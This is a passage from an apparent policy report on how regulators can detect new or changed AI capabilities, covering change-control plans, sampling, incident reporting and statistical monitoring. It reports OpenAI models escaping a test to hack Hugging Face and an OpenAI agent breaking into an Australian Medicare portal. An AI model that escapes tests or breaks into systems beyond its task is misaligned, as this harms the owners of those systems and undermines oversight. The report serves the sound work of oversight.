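Medical regulators have a more formal way to follow changes. In the United States, a company normally needs the FDA's agreement before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that improves with new data could therefore need a new application every few months. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

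The FDA expects such a plan to have three parts. The maker describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will develop and test each change, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

For example, the maker of software that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it each year on images from more hospitals. The plan requires each new version to find at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms than the previous version. If a version passes, the maker releases it and records the results. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. Detecting tumours as well would go beyond the device's approved purpose, so the maker would need to submit a new application.

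The plan works well because the device's maker decides when to retrain the software and knows what it has changed. If the device instead sends each X-ray to another company's general-purpose model, that company decides when the model changes and may not say how. The device's maker then can't describe the next change to the FDA in advance.

The maker can use a fixed, dated version of the model, or run its own copy, and test a newer version under its plan before switching. But developers eventually retire old versions, and the model behind a fixed name may still change. If the developer withdraws the version before a replacement has passed the tests, the maker must stop the service or use a model that it has not finished checking. A contract that guarantees access for long enough to complete the tests would solve most of this problem. Running its own copy would give the maker more control,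 but not every developer allows that.

Under the plan, the FDA would learn whether the new model was still good at finding fractures, but not necessarily that it could now also estimate a patient's age or recognise early heart disease from the same image. The maker could test for a few abilities outside the device's purpose and send surprising results to the FDA. The maker might hesitate, though, because a finding about heart disease could raise the question of whether doctors were already using the device to look for it.

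### Checking an AI prescriber in Utah

Utah has taken a different approach to an AI that makes medical decisions, with doctors checking its work in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 1 October. An AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

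The early stages give Utah direct evidence about the AI's decisions, which is more than a bank supervisor gets from a vendor's assurances. The last stage depends on how many cases the physician checks. If the AI makes a certain kind of error in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that one randomly chosen case does not contain it is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* cases contains it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

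1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With an error rate of 2 per cent, the chance that a sample of 50 cases includes at least one error is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. These values are illustrative and do not come from the pilot. A second weekly sample of 50 would raise the chance to about 87 per cent. If an error occurs in only one case in a thousand, a sample of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of including it, and the physician would need to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance.

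The formula assumes that the sample is random and that the physician always recognises the error. If the physician recognises it only half the time, the chance of catching the 2 per cent error in 50 cases falls to just under 40 per cent. A physician could easily miss the error that often if the AI gives a convincing explanation for a poor choice.

Catching one error is also easier than noticing that the error rate has changed. If an update doubled the rate from 2 to 4 per cent, the physician would on average find two errors in each sample of 50 instead of one. Differences this small often occur by chance, so several weeks might pass before the change became clear.

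The stages are based on the number of patients treated, but a record of 500 patients is good evidence only about the version of the AI that treated them. If the company changed the underlying model after the 500th patient, the weekly sample would come from a system that had not gone through the earlier stages. The state could avoid this by restarting the count after every major change, perhaps requiring fewer cases if the company's own tests showed little difference.

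The checks could also miss a large improvement, because they show Utah only the abilities that the AI is allowed to use. The AI can prescribe only from its short list, which protects patients, but a physician who reads its prescriptions will not learn that a new version could also diagnose skin cancer.

### Direct oversight of suppliers

Financial regulators have begun to oversee some suppliers directly, because hundreds of firms may depend on the same company and a failure there could stop payments across a country. The UK and the EU formally designate the suppliers they will oversee. In the United States, regulators can examine a supplier if it does certain work for a bank.

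| | UK critical third party regime | EU's DORA | US Bank Service Company Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it covers a supplier | The Treasury designates it | EU financial authorities designate it | It performs a covered service for a bank |
| Suppliers designated | Four, all cloud providers | 19, including cloud, data centre and network companies | None, because the Act does not use designation |
| Specialist model developers | None | None | Possible if their service to a bank is covered |
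| Main subject | Resilience of services to finance | Technology risk to financial firms | The service, as if the bank performed it itself |

The UK regime began with legislation in 2023, and the first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the four designated companies, which are the British or European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The regulators can gather information from them, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules. The Treasury may designate any number of additional suppliers.

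These companies also have their own AI models or host other developers' models, so a bank that reaches a model through one of these clouds is using a supplier that the regulators oversee. But the regulators' powers cover only the systemic services that the supplier provides to the financial sector. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that oversight is limited to the resilience of those services, and that designation is not the same as authorisation. The regulators would have a clear interest if a hosted model stopped working and payments failed, but a weak basis for using these powers if the model kept working and became much better at manipulating customers.

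DORA covers more suppliers. It requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU authorities used these registers to choose the first 19 critical providers. The registers could also help with detection because, for important functions, they include significant subcontractors, and so may reveal that many banks depend on the same model through different software vendors. However, they would not show when that model changes.

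Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the EU list. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, but there is no timetable.

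If the EU did designate a developer, the overseer could request information, carry out investigations and inspections, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties. Under DORA, the overseer assesses whether a provider manages the risks that its technology poses to financial firms, including risks to the security, quality and continuity of the service. It could therefore ask how the developer tests a new version before banks receive it. A request for information about everything the model can do would be harder to justify, particularly for abilities that no financial customer uses.

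European regulators may also have less control over foreign suppliers than the list suggests. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how far oversight can reach US cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. Regulators would have the same difficulty with an American developer whose researchers and test results are in California. The companies' reported interest in being listed is therefore important, because a developer that wants to be on the list would probably cooperate.

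The US Bank Service Company Act, which dates from 1962, takes a simpler approach. When a bank pays another company to do certain work, such as bookkeeping, preparing statements or "statistical, or similar functions", federal regulators can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. Examiners have already used the Act at large technology companies; in 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia.

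A developer whose model prepares a bank's customer statements could plausibly come under the Act. The Act is less certain to cover the developer of a general chatbot that a bank gives its staff, because lawmakers in 1962 were thinking of cheque sorting and ledgers. Even when the Act applies, it covers only the developer's work for the bank. An examiner could ask how the developer controls changes to that service, but would have less reason to ask about an unreleased model.

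Regulators could still use the 30-day notice to gather information with little extra effort. If they asked banks to name the underlying model in each notice and to update the notice when the model changed, regulators would have much of the list that surveys provide only every two years. Banks would object to sending a notice for every small update, so regulators would have to limit the request to new versions and major new tools.

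Designating developers in the UK and the EU would give supervisors regular contact with people at each company who knew about its next release, in addition to formal powers. An official who speaks to them every month is much more likely to hear about a surprising test result than one who has to find the right person after reading about it in the press. This is a good reason to designate the main developers, even under rules that are mostly about keeping services running.

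Another risk is that banks would treat designation as approval of a model and do fewer checks of their own. The UK regulators try to prevent this by stressing that firms remain responsible for their suppliers. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports similar advice from the European Central Bank, which recommends that financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers, prepare alternatives and monitor models more closely.

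Like the PRA's power over service providers, all three regimes apply to a developer only through its business with financial firms. A developer with no such customers would not be covered, even if its model could break into banks' systems.

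## Incident reports, adverse-event data and complaints

If an attacker uses a general-purpose model to break into a bank, the bank usually has to report the break-in to its supervisor, no matter who developed the model. Hospitals, device makers and companies that hold personal data have similar duties, and members of the public can complain. A regulator can learn about a model from these reports and complaints even if it has no power over the developer.

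### How an event becomes a signal

Suppose a nurse asks a general-purpose chatbot for the dose of a child's medicine, gives the child the dose it suggests, which is ten times too high, and the child becomes ill. For incident reports to reveal the problem, someone first has to notice the overdose and connect it with the chatbot, although the hospital's notes may say only that a nurse gave the wrong dose. The hospital then has to report the incident, either because the harm is serious enough to require it or voluntarily, on a form that may have a box for the drug's name but none for the chatbot's. Finally, an analyst has to find the report among thousands of others and see that several more resemble it.

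In fraud cases, the link to AI is often the hardest part to establish, because a customer who followed a cloned voice's instructions can describe the call but not the model that generated the voice.

Complaints have a lower threshold, because people can complain about anything that bothers them. But the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service mainly handles complaints about regulated firms, so someone who loses money by following a general-purpose chatbot's pension advice will probably never appear in its figures. Data protection authorities are better placed, because the GDPR gives people a right to complain to them about how any company, including an AI developer, handles their personal data.

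*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

### Who must report, and to whom

The table compares eight duties to report. The first four are older rules for banks, medical devices and personal data, and the rest are specific to AI.

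| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU's DORA | Financial firms | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Financial supervisor |
| US 36-hour rule | Banks | Computer-security incident that materially disrupts the bank, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after determining that it has occurred | Federal bank regulator |
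| FDA device reports | Device makers; hospitals have separate duties | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controllers | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
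| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services |
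| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The four older rules and SB 53 are in force. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by AEI, an American think tank.

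Article 73 has little practical effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define them. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. After that, some reports should reach financial supervisors directly, because these supervisors will normally be the market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services.

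The reports that go straight to financial and medical regulators come from licensed firms and device makers, which often know little about the underlying model. Developers know much more, but their reports mostly go to authorities with no special knowledge of banking or medicine. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't have to. New York's arrangement is unusual because its new office will be part of a financial regulator, so a warning about a model could reach that regulator's bank supervisors.

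The reporting thresholds exclude many signs of new capabilities. DORA and the US banking rule cover damage to systems, data or services, so a bank need not report under either that its assistant has become very good at persuading customers to borrow if the assistant is working normally. A hospital also has no duty to send the FDA a device report about the nurse's overdose case, because a general-purpose chatbot is usually not a device.

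California's threshold is high even for developers, since most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, the governor ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

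### What device reports reveal about AI

The FDA has collected reports about medical devices for decades and publishes most of them in its MAUDE database. In a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues examined the reports on about 950 devices with AI functions. They concluded that the system was not good enough to assess whether such devices are safe and effective.

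Reports about TruDi, a device that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, illustrate how hard such data can be to interpret. The device had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries since. Such a large increase deserves investigation, but surgeons may have used the device in many more operations after the change. The company that now owns it replied that the reports show only that the device was in use when something went wrong.

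The FDA at least knew which product the reports concerned and roughly when it had changed, but a regulator looking at reports about a general-purpose chatbot would often know neither.

### A way to find patterns

Drug regulators face a similar problem, because they receive many reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. One method they use, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares the share of reports on one product that mention a given problem with the share for all other products.

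Suppose a medical regulator collects reports about AI assistants and wants to know whether one of them is unusually likely to give wrong doses. In this invented example, it sorts the reports into four groups:

| | Mentions a wrong dose | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This assistant | *a* = 30 | *b* = 570 | 600 |
| All other assistants | *c* = 200 | *d* = 19,800 | 20,000 |

The ratio is:

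PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (30/600) / (200/20,000) = 0.05/0.01 = 5

Wrong doses make up 5 per cent of the reports on this assistant and 1 per cent of the reports on the others, a ratio of 5, where 1 would mean no difference. Analysts often look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the problem, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. Here the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.4 to 7.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

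The method needs only the reports, and a regulator could run it every night on every assistant and every type of problem. It is useful for deciding what to investigate first, but a ratio of 5 does not mean that the assistant is five times as dangerous.

### Why the ratio can mislead

The biggest gap is in the usage figures. Suppose people had 6 million medical conversations with this assistant and 20 million with all the others. This assistant would then have 5 reports of wrong doses per million conversations, compared with 10 per million for the rest. Its ratio would still be 5, but only because its users report so few other problems.

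Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If a login fault led to another 2,400 complaints about the assistant, reports of wrong doses would make up 30 out of 3,000, or 1 per cent. The ratio would drop to 1 and the signal would disappear, even though the same patients had received the same wrong doses.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies for the missing figures, such as the number of users, usage by sector and what people use the applications for. Companies may regard these figures as commercially sensitive. If people run a downloadable model on their own computers, no company has the figures.

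Under-reporting matters more because people are more likely to report some kinds of problem than others. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose to 120 people and one in twenty reports it. The regulator receives 6 reports. Given the 570 reports of other problems, the ratio is about 1. If a newspaper then runs a story about wrong doses and one in four of the 120 reports the error, the regulator receives 30 reports and the ratio rises to 5, even though the assistant has not changed.

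Analysts can miss a sudden change in a model if the forms don't record its version. Of the 600 reports, 500 might concern an old version and include 5 wrong doses, while 100 concern a new version and include 25. The old version then has a ratio of 1 and the new one a ratio of 25. Without the version, the analyst sees only the combined ratio of 5 and can't tell a slight long-standing weakness from a serious new fault. A date would help a little, but users often can't tell when the model behind a name has changed, as the long history of the name "deepseek-chat" shows. The regulator would do better to ask deployers to keep any version number that the developer's system returns with each answer.

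Even perfect reports would mainly cover failures. If an AI assistant became much better at calculating doses, people would file fewer reports about it and no analyst would investigate, even though better answers can also change the risk.

### Grok's image editing in January 2026

Sometimes the public notices a new capability before any formal report is due. On 24 December 2025, the social network X added a feature that let users edit pictures on the site with the model Grok, without asking the person who posted them. Users soon began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly.

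Grok could already produce sexualised images, but the new feature made it very easy to produce them from photographs of real people and show them to everyone who followed the conversation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a random sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

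Researchers, journalists and the women in the photographs raised the alarm around the New Year. On 2 January 2026, nine days after the feature appeared, French ministers referred the matter to prosecutors and India's technology ministry demanded that X act within 72 hours. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Indonesia blocked access to Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January.

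The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, contacted X and its AI company, xAI, in early January and announced a formal investigation on 3 February, 41 days after the feature appeared. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for much of the EU, opened its inquiry on 17 February. Officials had probably known about the images for weeks before these formal decisions.

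This was fast compared with the two years between surveys of UK financial firms, but it depended on the images being public. If people had made the same images in private conversations with a chatbot, the women would have been unlikely to find out. The harm was also easy to recognise, whereas nobody can tell from a single refused loan that a model has learned to infer a customer's illness.

An earlier warning came in August 2025, when the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate the "spicy" mode of Grok's image generator, which could produce sexualised pictures. A complaint like this can alert a regulator to an ability before most people start using it, but only if its staff treat the complaint as evidence of what the model can do. By January 2026, regulators were responding to widespread harm. X restricted the feature that month, after millions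 of images had appeared.

### The OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

The public could not see what happened in Australia in June 2026. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an experimental agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent was for internal training and evaluation and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

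Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a detailed timeline based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal details had been obtained.

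OpenAI did not know about the Medicare portal breach when it happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company began reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of the agents' runs.

On 10 September, OpenAI reported a flaw by emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and began to assess the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, the same day. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

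OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach internally, on 12 August, and the email came 29 days later, 83 days after the breach. A law with a 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have brought the email forward by 26 days, to 15 August, which was still 57 days after the breach. A 15-day deadline like California's would have brought it forward by only 14 days. A much shorter delay would have required OpenAI to notice sooner what its agent was doing in June.

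The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious cyberattacks but not for novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the breach was new in any important way, so its wider implications did not get early attention across government. A sector regulator could easily make the same mistake by treating a new capability as an ordinary software flaw and closing the case once it is fixed.

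### What Australia proposed

The review recommended that the government consider making AI safety reporting mandatory, with deadlines. The reports would cover cyber incidents involving AI agents and "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

Australia also announced plans for six duties on developers of the most advanced models. Developers would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the aim was for reporting to happen "immediately"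 (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).

None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and has not said how quickly developers would have to report incidents. On 18 September, several days before the public heard about the Medicare breach, cmwlsn (2026) noted in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that proposed national standards already included such reporting.

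*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed mandatory incident reporting for deployed AI systems, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Extending the proposal to models that a developer uses only internally would close an important gap, since a regime limited to deployed systems might well have missed OpenAI's experimental agent. GovAI recommends also covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

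The new AI regulator would also need to pass reports on to sector regulators. For example, a developer's report of a break-in at a health portal would matter to the regulators of hospitals, insurers and banks that use similar software. If the AI regulator didn't share the report, they could go months without learning of the break-in.

### Abilities nobody has used yet

Incident reports and complaints can reveal a capability only after someone has used it. If a new model can imitate any bank customer's voice after hearing five seconds of speech, but no one has tried it on a bank, banks have nothing to report and customers have nothing to complain about, even though the capability may be widely available. The first report may come after a criminal has used it a thousand times.

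Near-miss reporting could give regulators some warnings earlier. NASA has run a confidential aviation safety reporting system in the United States since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers use it to describe mistakes that did not end in an accident, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The FDA similarly requires device makers to report dangerous malfunctions even if nobody was hurt. Under DORA, financial firms can voluntarily report significant cyber threats before they cause an incident.

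For AI, this would help most when someone has tried to use an ability and failed. If a bank's staff stopped a payment because they suspected a voice was cloned, the bank could report it before any customer lost money. In the Australian case, the agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would count as a near miss. If OpenAI had monitored its agents closely enough to notice that attempt, it might have stopped the agent before it reached the Medicare portal.

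Near-miss reporting would have helped bank supervisors less in the case of Claude Mythos. Anthropic's staff deliberately used the model to find software flaws and succeeded, which is hard to describe as a near miss. A chatbot that becomes excellent at pension advice would not produce a near miss either. In both cases the regulator needs a test result, which a developer could supply under a standing request but would have no reason to include in an incident report.

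The number of reports would also be a problem, because banks block huge numbers of attempted frauds and a regulator would learn nothing new about AI from most of them. The regulator could keep the number manageable by asking banks to report only the first few cases of a method they had not seen before, with the model and version if known. Bank staff would then have to judge what was new, which the Australian officials found difficult.

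Companies also have to be willing to report. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the Australian review suggests exploring protections like the country's existing "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict what the government can do with information a company provides about a cyber incident. GovAI similarly recommends trying out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

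The same review asks officials to consider making it a criminal offence for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that AI companies are too rich for fines to work and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. He may be right about fines, but an engineer who fears prosecution will be less willing to record a near miss. A reasonable compromise would bar prosecutors from using information a company reports voluntarily, but let them bring a case based on evidence they find independently.

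Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has also called for better incident reporting. A shared form that recorded the model, its version and its tools would improve every channel in the table, but it would still leave out abilities that developers have found in tests and nobody has used. Developers can already tell one another about some of these under an agreement, run through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about "capabilities of concern", such as advanced cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes the agreement but found the details of its use unclear. The forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides published by the US standards agency NIST. A bank supervisor would therefore learn what the companies had told each other only if one of them, or a government body they had informed, decided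 to pass it on.

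## Testing a deployed model for changes

A regulator can look for new abilities without waiting for anyone to report them. It can open an account with a developer as a paying customer and give the model tasks. This requires no legal power over the developer, and the regulator can test models that no licensed firm uses.

### A monitoring programme

Suppose the FCA wants to know when general-purpose models become good enough to do much of a pension adviser's work. A basic programme would have five steps:

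1. Experienced advisers write 200 tasks, each with an invented customer, a question and a reference answer. They keep the tasks private, because a developer could train its model on published ones.
2. Staff give every task to each model several times, because a model can answer the same question differently.
3. They record the date, the model's exact version, its standing instructions, its tools, its computing budget and its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.
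4. They mark the answers and use a statistical test to compare the scores with earlier ones.
5. If a score has changed, an adviser reads old and new answers side by side to find out why.

Recording which version was tested can be difficult. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned names through their APIs, but customers can often use a general name instead, which the developer may point to a newer version at any time. Only two of the nine publish a list of the version each general name currently refers to. Testing under both names makes sense, because the versioned name gives a stable comparison and the general name shows what customers get if they never choose a version. Results can also depend on where the regulator buys access. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same model might answer a question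 on one service and not on the other.

The developer receives the private tasks every time the regulator runs them, so the tasks may not stay private. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of tasks and a fresh one. If a new version does much better than the old one on the fixed tasks but no better on fresh tasks of the same kind, the regulator should suspect that the model has learned the fixed tasks.

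The framework also includes a simple measure of how much an update has changed a system's behaviour:

*D* = Pr[*g*_*t*(*x*) ≠ *g*_(*t*+1)(*x*)]

Here *g*_*t*(*x*) is the kind of outcome that version *t* produces for request *x*, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or approving an action. If 12 of 200 requests get a different kind of outcome after an update, *D* is 6 per cent, and the adviser can start by reading those 12. But if both versions answer every question, *D* is zero even when the new answers are far better, so the regulator also needs the scores.

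### How many tasks the test needs

The number of tasks depends on how large an improvement the regulator wants to detect. Suppose a model's success rate rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The standard approximation for the number of independent tasks per version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so the test would wrongly report a difference between two equally good versions one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real change of this size four times in five.

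For a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 tasks. For a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, it gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. Both rises double the success rate, but the regulator needs more than ten times as many tasks to be confident of the second because successes are so rare. The smaller rise can still matter a great deal in fraud, since a criminal who makes 10,000 attempts would succeed 200 times instead of 100.

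Large jumps are much easier to detect, so a regulator with a small budget can still find them. A rise from 10 to 50 per cent would show up with fewer than 20 tasks, although a set that small would cover only a little of an adviser's work.

Running one task ten times gives less information than running ten different tasks once each. If a model has learned a rule about pension transfers incorrectly, it will probably fail a task that depends on that rule every time. If *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same task, *n* tasks run *m* times each give about as much information as *nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent results. With 200 tasks, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the regulator's 1,000 results are equivalent to about 333 independent ones.

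Using the same tasks for both versions usually makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version solves 20 of 200 tasks and the new one solves 40, including 25 that the old one failed, but fails 5 that the old one solved. If the update had made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. Comparing only the totals, without tracking which tasks changed, would give a probability of about 50 in 10,000.

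### Weekly results and false alarms

False alarms accumulate when staff repeat a test every week. At a significance level of 5 per cent, weekly tests of a model that never changes would produce on average 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year for each measure. A regulator that tracked 20 measures would get about one a week. A stricter significance level would reduce the number of false alarms, but the regulator would miss more small, lasting improvements.

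A method from factory quality control, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, handles this better. It is called a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, and it adds up small differences from week to week:

*S*_*t* = max(0, *S*_(*t*−1) + *x*_*t* − *k*)

In this formula *x*_*t* is the score in week *t*, and *k* is an allowance slightly above the usual score. A score above *k* raises the total *S* and a score below *k* lowers it, but never below zero. The chart gives an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*.

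Suppose a model normally solves 10 of 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of 3, and the regulator wants to know if the average rises to 13. It sets *k* halfway between the two, at 11.5, and *h* at 12. In this invented example the model improves in week 4:

| Week | Tasks solved (*x*_*t*) | Running total (*S*_*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 |
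| 6 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 15 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 13 | 13 (alarm) |

None of these scores would have set off an alarm by itself, because a single score must be at least 16 to do so at the 5 per cent level. With these settings, the regulator would get a false alarm about once in six years if the model never changed. A rise in the average score to 13 would take about eight weeks to detect, and a jump to 20 would take two weeks. Before choosing *h*, the regulator should test a fixed version of the model for several weeks to measure how much the score normally varies.

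### The drift study of 2023 and its critics

Researchers began to monitor chatbots in this way soon after ChatGPT appeared. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. A few months later, the best-known study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

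The researchers got their most striking result when they gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and told it to think step by step about whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 per cent. GPT-4 also stopped showing its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It was also less likely to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys in June.

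Many people concluded from the study that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that the study had measured behaviour and found no evidence of a loss of capability. Its first version had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" when asked if a number was prime would have scored 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They concluded that neither version could really tell whether a number was prime.

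The study had also marked programming answers by whether the code ran exactly as the model wrote it. The June version tended to add text around the code, so it lost marks for the format even when the code was correct.

The figures of 84 and 51 per cent come from a revised version of the study that included numbers that were not prime, so the fall persisted when the researchers balanced the test. The results most likely differ because of the choice of numbers. The critics removed any number with a factor below 30, while the revised study drew its numbers at random, so about half were even and easy to rule out. This suggests that the March version could spot easy cases when it reasoned aloud, and that the June version had stopped doing so. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou as saying that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting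 better or worse.

A regulator could easily repeat these mistakes. If the right answer to every pension task were "do not transfer", a model that had only become more cautious would look like a better adviser. The tasks need a mixture of right answers, and staff should mark the advice, not its layout. They should also ask each question in several ways and record two scores, one for an ordinary request and one for the best method they have found. The ordinary score shows what most customers get, and the best score is closer to what the model can do.

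### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A score records only whether each answer is right or wrong, but researchers have also developed tests that compare the full text of a model's answers. A regulator could ask a model the same questions many times in January and again in February, then test whether both sets of answers could have come from an unchanged model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the method that most later work builds on. They line up two answers and count the positions at which both have the same token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then calculate a distance between the two collections:

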